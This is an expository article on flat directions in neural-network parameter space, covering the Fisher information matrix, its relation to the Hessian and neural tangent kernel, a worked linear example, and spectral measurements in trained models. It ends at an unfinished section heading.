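# Flat Directions in Neural-Network Parameter Space and the Fisher Information Spectrum

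## Parameters, outputs and the Fisher information matrix

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A small change to the parameters in one direction can shift every prediction, while a change of the same size in another direction has no measurable effect. The Fisher information matrix measures this difference in sensitivity. Statisticians developed it to work out how precisely data can determine a model's parameters. Its eigenvalues give the sensitivity of the output along a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space. In the networks that researchers have measured, a few eigenvalues are large and most are close to zero. Directions with small eigenvalues are called "flat" or "sloppy", and those with large eigenvalues are called "sensitive" or "stiff". Flat directions matter for the question of how many parameters a network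 really has, which has no simple answer.

### From parameters to a distribution over outputs

The network's P parameters form a list θ, which is a point in a space of P dimensions. Given an input x, the network returns C numbers, f(x; θ). Comparing two settings of θ requires a distance between outputs, and the usual choice treats the C numbers as describing a probability distribution p_θ(y|x) over possible outputs y. In regression, p_θ is a Gaussian with variance one, centred on f(x; θ). In classification, the softmax function exponentiates each of the C numbers and divides by their sum to give one probability per class. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary training already fits these distributions to the data, because minimizing squared error is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the data under the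 Gaussian, and minimizing cross-entropy is the same as maximizing it under the softmax distribution.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between two such distributions as the average of log p_θ − log p_{θ+dθ} over outputs drawn from p_θ. It is zero when the distributions agree and grows as they become easier to tell apart. At a divergence of 0.005, for instance, the odds in favour of p_θ over p_{θ+dθ} typically grow by a factor of e every 200 observations.

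Now take a small step dθ and expand to second order:

log p_{θ+dθ} ≈ log p_θ + dθᵀ∇log p_θ + ½ dθᵀ(∇²log p_θ) dθ

Average over outputs drawn from p_θ. The leading terms cancel. The linear term vanishes too, because the average of ∇log p_θ is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. Only the quadratic term survives, and averaging it over inputs as well gives

KL(p_θ ‖ p_{θ+dθ}) ≈ ½ dθᵀF dθ, where F = −E[∇²log p_θ] = E[∇log p_θ (∇log p_θ)ᵀ].

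This P × P matrix F is the Fisher information matrix. Its two forms agree for the same reason that the linear term vanished: differentiating a total probability of one gives zero, however many times one does it. The error in the approximation is of third order in the length of the step. (In Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, the formula appears without the ½. The omission leaves F and its eigenvalues as they are.)

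F is symmetric, so it has P perpendicular unit eigenvectors v_i, with F v_i = λ_i v_i. The eigenvalues λ_i are never negative because F is an average of outer products. A step of length ε along v_i changes the output distribution by a divergence of about ½λ_iε², and when a step combines several eigenvectors, their contributions add. A step along v_i that produces a divergence of δ is therefore about √(2δ/λ_i) long. For the same divergence, a step can be a hundred times longer along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 than along one with eigenvalue 100.

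An eigenvector of F usually mixes many parameters, so a flat direction is not the same as an unimportant weight. Each diagonal entry of F measures the sensitivity to one parameter with all others held fixed. These entries can all be positive even when most of the eigenvalues are zero, as the worked example below shows.

### The Jacobian and the softmax factor

The derivatives of the C outputs with respect to the P parameters form a C × P matrix, the Jacobian; write J_n for its value on the n-th input. In regression, the gradient of log p_θ on that input is J_nᵀ(y − f). When y comes from the model's own Gaussian, y − f has the identity matrix as its covariance, so it drops out of the average and leaves

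F = (1/N) Σ_n J_nᵀJ_n

for N inputs. In this case dθᵀF dθ is just the mean squared change in the output, to leading order, and a step of length ε along v_i moves the output by a root-mean-square amount of ε√λ_i.

Classification inserts one more factor. Let g be the vector of softmax probabilities. The gradient of log p_θ with respect to the outputs is then a vector with a one in the place of the class y and zeros elsewhere, minus g. Its covariance under the model's own predictions is Q = diag(g) − ggᵀ, and so

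F = (1/N) Σ_n J_nᵀQ_nJ_n.

Q depends on how confident the network's predictions are. With two classes, its one non-zero eigenvalue is 0.5 when the classes are equally likely and about 0.02 when the network puts 99% on one class. In *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019) conclude that each eigenvalue of the softmax Fisher matrix is at most as large as its counterpart in the plain Jacobian product, because no eigenvalue of Q exceeds one. They also trained five three-layer networks of width 2,000 on artificial two-class data with cross-entropy loss. The largest eigenvalue of the plain product stayed the same throughout training, while that of the softmax Fisher matrix fell towards zero as the fit improved. A classifier can therefore look flat merely because its predictions on the given inputs have become confident, even though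 its raw outputs still respond to the parameters as strongly as before.

### The neural tangent kernel and the bound on rank

Stacking the N Jacobians gives a matrix J with CN rows and P columns. For regression, F = JᵀJ/N. Multiplying in the opposite order gives JJᵀ, a CN × CN matrix called the neural tangent kernel. Each entry is the inner product of two output gradients, usually on two different inputs. A large entry means that a parameter step that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other.

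The two matrices share their non-zero eigenvalues, up to the factor 1/N. If JᵀJv = μv with v and μ non-zero, then multiplying both sides by J gives JJᵀ(Jv) = μ(Jv). The vector Jv is non-zero, because otherwise μv would be zero, so Jv is an eigenvector of the kernel with the same eigenvalue μ. The same argument, with J and Jᵀ swapped, works from the kernel to JᵀJ.

When P is far larger than CN, finding the non-zero eigenvalues from the CN × CN matrix takes much less computation than finding them from F, and Karakida and colleagues used the smaller matrix in their experiments. The CN × CN matrix has at most CN non-zero eigenvalues, so F has rank at most CN. This bound also holds for classification, because inserting Q cannot raise the rank. Q can lower the rank to (C − 1)N, because adding the same constant to all C outputs leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For a network with 25 million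 parameters and ten outputs, examined on 50,000 inputs, F has at most 500,000 non-zero eigenvalues. At least 24.5 million eigenvalues are therefore zero, whatever the architecture or training. This result applies to those 50,000 inputs, and a step along a direction with zero eigenvalue may well change the output on an input outside the sample.

Papers on the kernel usually rescale the weights, dividing out their typical size at initialization. Karakida and colleagues point out that this changes the eigenvalues. The kernel and the Fisher matrix therefore match only if both use the same parameters, which matters when comparing published spectra.

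### The Hessian and its residual term

Much of the experimental literature examines the Hessian instead. This is the matrix H of second derivatives of the training loss, where the loss is the average of −log p_θ(y_n|x_n) over the N training examples. The chain rule splits it in two:

H = F + (1/N) Σ_n Σ_k r_{nk} ∇²f_k(x_n)

Here r_{nk} is the residual of output k on example n. In regression it is the output minus the target. In classification it is the predicted probability of class k, minus one if k is the correct class. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* why the first part is exactly F. For the Gaussian and the softmax, the curvature of −log p_θ with respect to the outputs does not depend on y, so averaging over y drawn from the model gives the same result as using the observed y.

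The residual term vanishes if every residual is zero, or if the outputs are linear in the parameters, which makes ∇²f zero. It also averages out over a large sample if the residuals are pure noise around the network's own predictions. More generally, Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap between H and F by a quantity proportional to the total size of the residuals. So if a network fits its data closely and its outputs are reasonably smooth functions of θ, its Hessian is close to its Fisher matrix. Early in training, or on data that the network still fits poorly, the two can differ substantially, and H can have negative eigenvalues, which F never has.

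In regression, a perfect fit makes H equal to F without forcing F to zero. In classification, the residuals reach zero only as the predicted probabilities of the correct classes reach one, where Q is also zero. H and F then both vanish, so their agreement carries little information.

### Two matrices called the "empirical Fisher"

The definition of F averages over both inputs and outputs. The true distribution of inputs is unknown, so in practice researchers replace it with a sample. Karakida and colleagues, like other authors close to statistics, call the result the empirical Fisher matrix. This matrix, which appears in all the formulas above, still averages over outputs drawn from the model's own distribution.

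Many machine-learning papers use the same name for something else. They replace the model's outputs with the observed labels as well, and average the products of the actual training gradients:

(1/N) Σ_n ∇log p_θ(y_n|x_n) (∇log p_θ(y_n|x_n))ᵀ

For regression with one output, this matrix weights each input by its squared residual. An example that the network misses by 3 counts nine times as much as one it misses by 1, even if the network is equally sensitive on both. At a perfect fit the matrix is zero, whatever F is. More data would not fix the mismatch with F, because the matrix uses observed labels rather than labels drawn from the model. Drawing labels at random from the network's own predictions does give an unbiased estimate of F, and requires no more gradients. The observed-label matrix and F approach each other if the model's distribution approaches the true one, but Kunstner and colleagues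 think this will seldom happen in practice. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, had already judged the observed-label matrix "considerably less useful" as a guide to curvature.

How much the choice matters in practice is less clear. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares several versions of the matrix, using the diagonal of each to protect a network's old skills while it learns new tasks. On a sequence of five image-classification tasks, the exact computation reached 84.91% accuracy, the observed-label version 83.28%, and training without protection 69.53%. The 1.6-point gap between the first two is only suggestive, given standard errors of 0.65 and 0.77. On an easier benchmark, all versions reached about 99%, but a variant that sums gradients over batches before squaring them needed a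 penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. This result is more troubling for anyone interpreting eigenvalues, because it means that matrices published under the same name can differ enormously in scale.

### A linear network with a million flat directions

All of this becomes concrete in a network simple enough to solve by hand. Take 1,000 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units, a single output and no nonlinearity:

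f(x) = u·(Wx + b) + s

W holds 1,000,000 weights, b holds 1,000 hidden biases, u holds 1,000 output weights, and s is one more bias, for a total of P = 1,002,001 parameters. The weights are random draws from a Gaussian with variance 1/1,000, and the biases are random draws from a Gaussian with variance 0.1. Each input has 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variance one.

Multiplying out the brackets gives f(x) = a·x + c, with a = Wᵀu and c = u·b + s. The thousand slopes in a and the constant c fix the function completely, so the network's million parameters affect its output only through these 1,001 numbers.

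To find the spectrum, let A be the 1,001 × P matrix of derivatives of (a, c) with respect to θ. The gradient of the output on input x is Aᵀ(x, 1). Standard Gaussian inputs have mean zero and the identity as covariance, so averaging over them gives F = AᵀA. By the argument used for the kernel, this has the same non-zero eigenvalues as AAᵀ, which is only 1,001 × 1,001 and easy to write down in blocks:

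- The block for the slopes is |u|²I + WᵀW.
- The entry for the constant is |u|² + |b|² + 1.
- The entries linking the slopes to the constant form the vector Wᵀb.

Since u has 1,000 entries of variance 1/1,000, |u|² is close to 1. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices, puts the eigenvalues of WᵀW between 0 and 4, so those of the slope block run from about 1 to about 5. The biases contribute |b|² ≈ 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, which brings the entry for the constant to about 102. The linking vector has length about 10, which is small compared with the gap between 102 and 5, so it raises the top eigenvalue only to about 103. The other thousand eigenvalues stay between about 1 and 5, because adding one row and column to a symmetric matrix cannot make its second-largest eigenvalue exceed the original matrix's largest, and because every eigenvalue of AAᵀ is at least |u|². The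 remaining eigenvalues of F are exactly zero.

| Eigenvalue | How many | What a step changes | Typical output change for a step of length 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| near 100 | 1 | almost entirely the constant c | about 1 |
| about 1 to 5 | 1,000 | mostly the slopes a | 0.1 to 0.22 |
| exactly 0 | 1,001,000 | nothing, to first order | 0, to first order |

The one large eigenvalue comes from the biases. Moving the output weights u in proportion to the hidden biases b shifts every prediction by the same amount, and a step of the same length in any other direction changes the output less.

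Two published results allow a check. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021) proved in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* that, for linear networks without biases, the part of the Hessian corresponding to F has rank q(r + K − q), where r is the rank of the input covariance, K is the number of outputs, and q is the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. Here r = 1,000 and K = q = 1, so the rank is 1,000, and the constant term raises it to 1,001. Karakida and colleagues derived general formulas for the sum of the eigenvalues and the largest eigenvalue in wide random networks. With two layers of weights and a width of 1,000, these reduce to 1,000κ₁ for the sum and 1,000κ₂ for the maximum, where κ₁ measures the typical squared size of the gradients and κ₂ measures their overlap between different inputs. Here κ₁ is 2.1 and κ₂ is 0.1, so the formulas give a sum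 of 2,100 and a maximum of 100, compared with 2,102 and 103 from the direct calculation. The differences are lower-order terms that the wide-network limit drops.

The sum of the eigenvalues also equals the sum of the diagonal entries of F. None of these entries is zero, so changing any single parameter changes the output. The entries average 0.001 for weights in W and about 1.1 for output weights. Each of the million flat directions combines changes to several parameters whose effects on the output cancel.

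With a finite sample of inputs, the rank of F is at most CN. On 100 inputs the rank is 100, not 1,001. The formulas of Karakida and colleagues give a top eigenvalue of about 120, and the other 99 must average about 20 to keep the sum at 2,100. Only the number of inputs differs between the two calculations.

The Hessian of this network equals F only at a perfect fit. If the true relationship is linear, with slopes and a constant at distance ρ from (a, c), the Hessian's residual term has 2,000 non-zero eigenvalues, of which 1,000 equal +ρ and 1,000 equal −ρ. When ρ is near 1, these are as large in magnitude as many eigenvalues of F, and the residual term can give the loss curvature along directions in which F is exactly zero.

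### Small steps and large ones

F comes from derivatives at a single point θ, so it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of that point, and a finite step along a direction with eigenvalue zero can still change the output. In the linear network, increasing W and b by 1% and decreasing u by 1% is a step along such a direction, because the two changes cancel to first order. The parameter vector has length about 33, so the step has length about 0.33. It multiplies u·(Wx + b) by 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, which gives a KL divergence of roughly five billionths. A step of the same length along the most sensitive direction gives a divergence of more than 5.

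Moving a hundred times as far along the same straight line doubles W and b and reduces u to zero. The network then returns the constant s for every input, even though the sensitivity in this direction is zero under F. Multiplying W and b by some factor and dividing u by the same factor does preserve the function, but this rescaling follows a curve, and the flat direction is only the curve's tangent at the starting point.

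In a classifier, the quadratic formula can err in the other direction and overstate the effect of a large step. Where the network is undecided, F may be large along a direction that drives one class probability towards one, but once the probability is close to one, further steps change the output very little. The eigenvalues at θ are not enough to predict how large a step can be before either error appears, so measuring the effect of a large step requires running the network again at the new parameters.

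## Spectra and perturbation tests in trained networks

The Hessian of a language model with 120 billion parameters has more than 10²² entries, far too many to store. Researchers can still estimate its spectrum from a short series of Hessian-vector products, which don't require storing the matrix. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) uses this method on several open language models, the largest of which is OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. This is the first published spectrum of a language model of that size, though the method makes it coarse.

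### How Lanczos quadrature estimates a spectrum

The method, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, needs only the product Hv for a given vector v. This product is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss L changes as the parameters move along v, so two gradients are enough to approximate it:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

The rest goes as follows.

1. Draw a random vector q₁ of length one and compute Hq₁.
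2. Record the overlap α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁ and subtract α₁q₁ from Hq₁. Record the length β₁ of what remains, then rescale it to length one to get q₂.
3. Do the same with q₂, q₃ and so on, each time subtracting whatever overlaps with the earlier vectors.
4. After m rounds, write the α's on the diagonal of an m × m matrix T and the β's directly beside the diagonal, with zeros elsewhere.
5. Find the eigenvalues of T, and square the first entry of each of its unit eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue of T stands for a group of eigenvalues of H, and the squared entry estimates the fraction of the spectrum in that group.

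A random start works because q₁ has a small component along every eigenvector v_i of H. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) writes q₁ᵀHᵏq₁ as the sum of λ_iᵏ(v_i·q₁)², which is an average of λᵏ over the spectrum with weights (v_i·q₁)². The weights add up to one, and each is 1/P on average for a random q₁. T reproduces these averages for every k up to 2m − 1. Researchers often average the results from several random starts, and some then smooth the estimate with a Gaussian curve, an option that *WinQ* (2026) describes.

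The number of rounds limits the resolution. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, give a rule of thumb that m rounds resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Large negative eigenvalues in H effectively halve m, because the method has to locate both ends of the spectrum before it can resolve the middle. Rounding errors also make later vectors overlap with earlier ones, which gives T spurious copies of eigenvalues. Keeping every earlier vector in memory and subtracting the overlaps again in each round prevents this. Some blurring near zero remains, and *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) uses a threshold of one thousandth of the largest eigenvalue when counting negative ones.

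### Language models of up to 120 billion parameters

For the 120-billion-parameter model, Granziol and Juarev ran ten rounds on 64-token sequences from WikiText-2, without the correction for overlaps, which takes a lot of memory. Spurious copies are unlikely after so few rounds, since Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy only at around a hundred. Resolution is a bigger limitation, because by the rule of thumb ten rounds resolve nothing below about 1% of the largest eigenvalue, or about 4% when there are also large negative eigenvalues. The estimate can locate the two ends of the spectrum but cannot show how the billions of small eigenvalues are distributed.

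At the lower end of the spectrum, Granziol and Juarev found very large negative eigenvalues. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so these must come from the residual term of the Hessian. This makes the model's Hessian a poor approximation of its Fisher matrix on this text. Granziol and Juarev interpret the negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model had not memorized the text. They call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know what data OpenAI trained the model on.

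The measured spectrum depends strongly on the step size ε in the gradient formula. Granziol and Juarev varied ε on Pythia-160M, a small open model, using about 1,000 examples from its training data and the full correction for overlaps. Outliers appeared for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and at 0.01 they vanished, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Too small a step lets rounding error obscure the difference between the two gradients, and too large a step averages the curvature over too long a stretch. Their error analysis had put the best step for 32-bit arithmetic between 0.001 and 0.01, so it was not a reliable guide here. The run on the largest model used 0.0001, at the edge of the range that worked for Pythia-160M. Using thirty times as much data left the Pythia-160M spectrum almost unchanged, and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters gave a fairly consistent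 spectrum across the same range of steps.

### Curvature between layers

Many practical methods avoid the full matrix by assuming it is block-diagonal, keeping only the entries for pairs of parameters in the same layer and setting the rest to zero. K-FAC does this, then approximates each layer's Fisher block as a product of an activation covariance and a gradient covariance. Some methods for compressing language models make a similar assumption about the Hessian.

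Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption on two smaller models. They multiplied H by a random vector v and kept the part of the result for one layer. Then they set v to zero outside that layer, multiplied again, and compared that layer's part of the two results. If H were block-diagonal, the two would be identical, with relative error 0 and cosine similarity 1. On Qwen-0.6B, which has 28 layers, the average error on ordinary text was 0.94 and the average cosine was 0.31. On a 24-layer DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on programming problems, the error was 1.21 and the cosine was 0.004.

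The two Qwen figures are consistent. For a random vector, the contributions from inside and outside the layer should be roughly uncorrelated, so the squares of the error and the cosine should add up to about one, and they add up to 0.98. About 90% of the squared size of the product therefore comes from other layers. If the curvature were spread evenly over all pairs of 28 equal layers, that share would be 96%, so this Hessian is only slightly concentrated within layers.

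The figures for the coding model are harder to interpret. If the contribution from inside the layer were negligible, the error would be 1. Independent numerical noise in both products would explain an error above 1 with a cosine of zero, and pure noise would give an error of about 1.41. Some of the 1.21 may therefore come from the finite-difference formula rather than the model.

Both tests also concern the Hessian, whereas K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix. The difference could matter because, as *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) notes, the Hessian's residual term, which the Fisher matrix lacks, lies entirely between layers in networks of rectified linear units. Transformers are not purely of this kind, but some of their cross-layer curvature may still come from that term. The test results are therefore a serious problem for methods that assume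 a block-diagonal Hessian, but weaker evidence against block-diagonal Fisher approximations.

### A language model in finer detail

Meterez and colleagues used a much smaller model and far more rounds of the Lanczos method. They trained a transformer with 168 million parameters, 150 million of them outside the embedding layers, on 3 billion tokens of web text, and ran 1,200 rounds. Storing the vectors for one checkpoint took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 graphics processors. With that many rounds, they could resolve eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest. The method also recovered artificial spectra known in advance, and using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million to compute the matrix-vector products made no significant difference.

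Meterez and colleagues measured both the Hessian and its first part, the Gauss–Newton matrix, which for cross-entropy loss is the Fisher matrix F. In models trained with batches of 1 or 64 sequences, the spectrum had two parts. The first was a head of roughly 8,000 eigenvalues, close to the model's vocabulary size of 8,192 tokens. Their eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each token. With batches of 1,024 sequences, the head's eigenvectors were no longer concentrated in this layer, which the researchers attribute to how the Adam optimizer rescales the parameters.

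After the head, the spectrum had a long tail in which the i-th eigenvalue was roughly proportional to a power of i, with an exponent of about −0.96 for F and about −0.65 for the Hessian. The tail of F had the same shape at every batch size, with or without Adam's rescaling, and its eigenvectors were spread over the layers roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in each. The comparison covers roughly the 100,000th to the 10-millionth eigenvalue. About 94% of the directions lie beyond the 10-millionth, and the shape of the spectrum there is still unknown.

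### The largest curvature in OLMo-2

Tracking a single number through training takes less computation than estimating a spectrum. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) track critical sharpness, defined at any point in training as 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a step in the optimizer's update direction would raise the loss. To find η_c, they double or halve a trial rate until they have bracketed the point where the loss starts to rise, then narrow the bracket by bisection. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives.

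Critical sharpness is easiest to relate to the spectrum for gradient descent on a quadratic loss. With gradient g, a step at rate η changes the loss by −η|g|² + ½η²gᵀHg, which becomes positive once η exceeds 2|g|²/gᵀHg. The critical sharpness is gᵀHg/|g|², an average of the eigenvalues of H weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. It cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, and equals it only if the gradient points along the most sensitive direction. A similar relation holds approximately for optimizers such as Adam, with the Hessian taken in rescaled parameters.

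Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start of pre-training, then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens and during a later stage on 50 billion tokens of more selective data. Smaller networks had shown the same pattern, in which curvature tends to grow until training is on the verge of instability and can grow further as the learning rate falls.

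Critical sharpness can miss part of this growth. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with the whole dataset in each step, the largest eigenvalue rose from early in training, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped. The OLMo-2 results therefore show that curvature along the update direction increased, and make it likely that the largest eigenvalue did too. Critical sharpness gives no information about flat directions.

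A direction can be quite flat for one set of inputs and sensitive for another. In a variant of the experiment, Kalra and colleagues computed an update direction from a mixture of web text and mathematics and measured the critical sharpness of several other losses along it. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the critical sharpness for the original web text was about ten times that for the other tasks.

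### A recurrent network with every eigenvalue

In a small enough network, direct diagonalization gives the whole spectrum. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) trained five recurrent networks on a memory task. Each network receives occasional pulses of +1 or −1 on three channels and has to keep reporting the last pulse on each. Each network has 64 hidden units and 4,611 parameters.

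Huang and colleagues used the Hessian of half the mean squared difference between a network's outputs and those of the trained network, not the Hessian of the training loss. At the trained parameters this difference is zero on every input, so the residual term vanishes and the Hessian is exactly the regression Fisher matrix.

A few directions carry most of the curvature. One way to express this is the participation ratio, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i², which equals K when K eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Its value was 23.2 ± 1.6 across the five networks. Below the largest eigenvalues, though, the spectrum decays smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap at which one could separate sensitive directions from flat ones. The number of flat directions depends entirely on the threshold, as the medians over the five networks show:

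| Threshold, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Eigenvalues below it | Share of all 4,611 | Eigenvalues between this threshold and the one above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 | 99.0% | 46 (up to the largest) |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 95.8% | 147 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4,145 | 89.9% | 273 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 79.9% | 461 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,896 | 62.8% | 788 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 36.9% | 1,195 |

The last column, calculated from the second by subtraction, shows that each tenfold range contains roughly 1.5 to 1.9 times as many eigenvalues as the one before it. The largest eigenvalue is about 10.8. In the quadratic approximation, a step of length 1 along its eigenvector raises the output-matching loss by about 5.4, while an equally long step within the 4,418 flattest directions raises it by at most 0.0054.

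### The earlier record: classes and outliers

The observation that most directions are flat is about a decade old. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed exact Hessians of small classifiers. In networks trained to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 MNIST examples, nearly all eigenvalues were close to zero after training, and adding hidden units only added more eigenvalues near zero. In a simpler experiment, they trained networks with 18 to 434 parameters to separate two clouds of points in the plane. Two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest at every network size. When they widened the clouds into each other, these two eigenvalues grew well beyond the variation seen over 5,000 random initializations. They concluded that the isolated eigenvalues depend on the data and that the cluster at zero depends on the size of the network.

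In a follow-up, *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) tested both halves of this claim. They again trained digit classifiers on 1,000 examples and varied the hidden layer from 10 to 70 units (about 8,000 to 56,000 parameters). The curve formed by the 120 largest eigenvalues kept its shape. To test the other half, they generated artificial data with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes and counted the outliers in networks of about 4,000 to 5,500 parameters. In their main example, the number of outliers equalled the number of classes.

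The match between the number of outlier eigenvalues and the number of classes is less robust than later citations suggest, because it depends on both the network and the counting rule. Sagun and colleagues compared three rules for deciding where the outliers end. For networks of rectified linear units trained by gradient descent on 2, 5, 10 and 20 classes, looking for the bend in the curve gave 2, 5, 10 and 21 outliers, while cutting at the largest gap gave 3, 6, 11 and 4. With tanh in place of rectified linear units, the gap rule gave 2, 2, 2 and 3, and they reported no count for the bend.

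Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, studied networks of realistic size. The Hessian of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million parameters, had about ten outlier eigenvalues on each of three ten-class datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). To find the source of the spectrum's features, Papyan subtracted candidate matrices from the Hessian and checked which parts of the spectrum disappeared. Subtracting the Fisher part eliminated the outliers, while subtracting the residual term shrank the bulk considerably. Much of the bulk in a Hessian plot therefore comes from the residual term rather than from the small eigenvalues of F, even in a network trained for hundreds of epochs.

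The same technique works within F. For a classifier, F is a weighted sum of outer products of gradients, with one gradient for every training image and every label the image could have had. Papyan grouped these gradients by true class and candidate label and split F into parts accordingly:

- Differences between the average gradients of the C classes account for the C outliers.
- Differences between candidate labels within a class account for a further group of about C(C − 1) eigenvalues, which Papyan calls a mini-bulk.
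- Variation between images that share both a class and a candidate label accounts for the main bulk.

The mini-bulk is easy to miss on an ordinary plot. Papyan found it by adapting the Lanczos method to estimate the distribution of the logarithms of the eigenvalues. For VGG11 on 1,360 CIFAR-10 images, this distribution had three separate groups, each of which disappeared when Papyan removed the corresponding part of F. The mini-bulk was below the main bulk in this example, although Papyan's general scheme places it between the main bulk and the outliers. With larger samples, the mini-bulk and the main bulk merged. These results are for classification, and Papyan left regression to future work.

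### Moving the parameters and checking the predictions

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) tested the effect of longer steps in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*. In each test, they moved a trained network's parameters a fixed distance in a random direction within the span of a chosen set of Hessian eigenvectors, then compared the predictions before and after.

Their first network had five hidden layers of 20 units and 2,181 parameters, few enough to compute every eigenvector. It classified 1,000 points arranged in the plane as a "Swiss roll" of two interleaved spirals. A step of length 10 in the span of the 500 flattest directions, about half the length of the whole parameter vector, did not change the network's label for any point. A step of length 0.1 in the span of the three most sensitive directions visibly moved the boundary between the classes. The loss rose along flat directions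 only after steps much longer than the parameter vector.

The second test used a convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Maddox and colleagues computed only the 200 most sensitive directions and took random steps perpendicular to all of them. Across the range of step lengths they tried, more than 99% of both training and test images kept their predicted labels. The result on test images is more informative because the bound on the rank of F covers only the training inputs.

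Two features of the design make the tests easier to pass. First, they look for changes in labels, and a classifier's probabilities can shift considerably before the most likely class changes. Second, the direction of each step is random. In a space of about 61,800 dimensions, a random step has, on average, only 1/249 of its length along any one eigenvector, so it would barely move along the 201st direction even if the network were fairly sensitive to it. The CIFAR-10 result therefore shows that a typical direction outside the top 200 is harmless at these lengths, but not that every such direction is. This objection applies less to the Swiss-roll test, which used only the flattest quarter of the directions.

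Meterez and colleagues tested in a different way how far the local description holds. At several checkpoints, they replaced their language model with its linearization and the loss with a quadratic built from F, then continued training on this substitute. From the checkpoint at 90% of training, the substitute predicted the true decrease in loss to within 10% for at least another 8% of the token budget. From the checkpoint at 10% of training, it stayed that accurate for at most 0.3% of the budget. F at a single point therefore describes the loss well over the distances the optimizer covers late in training, but becomes outdated almost immediately early in training.

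### A few outliers with a bulk, or an even logarithmic spread

Authors often merge two descriptions of these spectra. In one, a few large eigenvalues are clearly separated from a bulk near zero. The other is a sloppy spectrum, in which the eigenvalues are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude, without a clear gap. Both imply that most directions are much flatter than the most sensitive ones, but they differ in how the eigenvalues between these extremes are distributed.

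An ordinary histogram cannot distinguish a bulk with outliers from a spectrum without a gap. In a histogram of the recurrent network's eigenvalues with a hundred equal bins from zero to the largest, about 4,565 of the 4,611 would land in the first bin and the other 46 would be scattered over the remaining 99. The plot would seem to show outliers and a bulk, although the spectrum has no gap. A low participation ratio cannot distinguish the two either, because it depends almost entirely on the largest eigenvalues. Distinguishing them requires a logarithmic scale and a measurement that resolves the small eigenvalues.

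By that standard, Papyan's VGG11 spectrum is the best evidence for outliers with a bulk, because the groups remain separate on a logarithmic scale. The exact spectra of Sagun and colleagues also support this description for small classifiers with rectified linear units, but much less clearly for those with tanh. The perturbation tests of Maddox and colleagues are compatible with either description. The spectrum of the 120-billion-parameter model is also compatible with both, because ten rounds of the Lanczos method resolve too little of it.

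The recurrent network's spectrum is smooth, has no gap, and comes closest to an even spread, but "evenly spread" describes it only loosely. If its 4,611 eigenvalues were spaced evenly on a log scale over nine orders of magnitude, each factor of ten would contain about 512 of them, and the participation ratio would be about 445. The measured ratio is 23, and the count per factor of ten rises from 147 to 1,195 as the eigenvalues get smaller.

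The language model of Meterez and colleagues fits neither description. Its head of about 8,000 eigenvalues resembles a set of outliers, with tokens in the role of classes. But the tail follows a power law instead of clustering at zero, and its eigenvalues are far from evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. With an exponent of −0.96, each tenfold range contains about 11 times as many eigenvalues as the range above it. With the Hessian's exponent of −0.65, it contains about 35 times as many.

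The networks with the clearest outliers are classifiers, and the one without a gap has continuous outputs and no classes. The classes may explain this difference, but the networks also differ in size, architecture and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. When a spectrum has a gap, every threshold inside it gives the same count of sensitive directions. In the recurrent network, which has no gap, lowering the threshold from a hundredth to a ten-millionth of the largest eigenvalue raises the count from 46 to 2,910.

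## The view that concentration comes from network width

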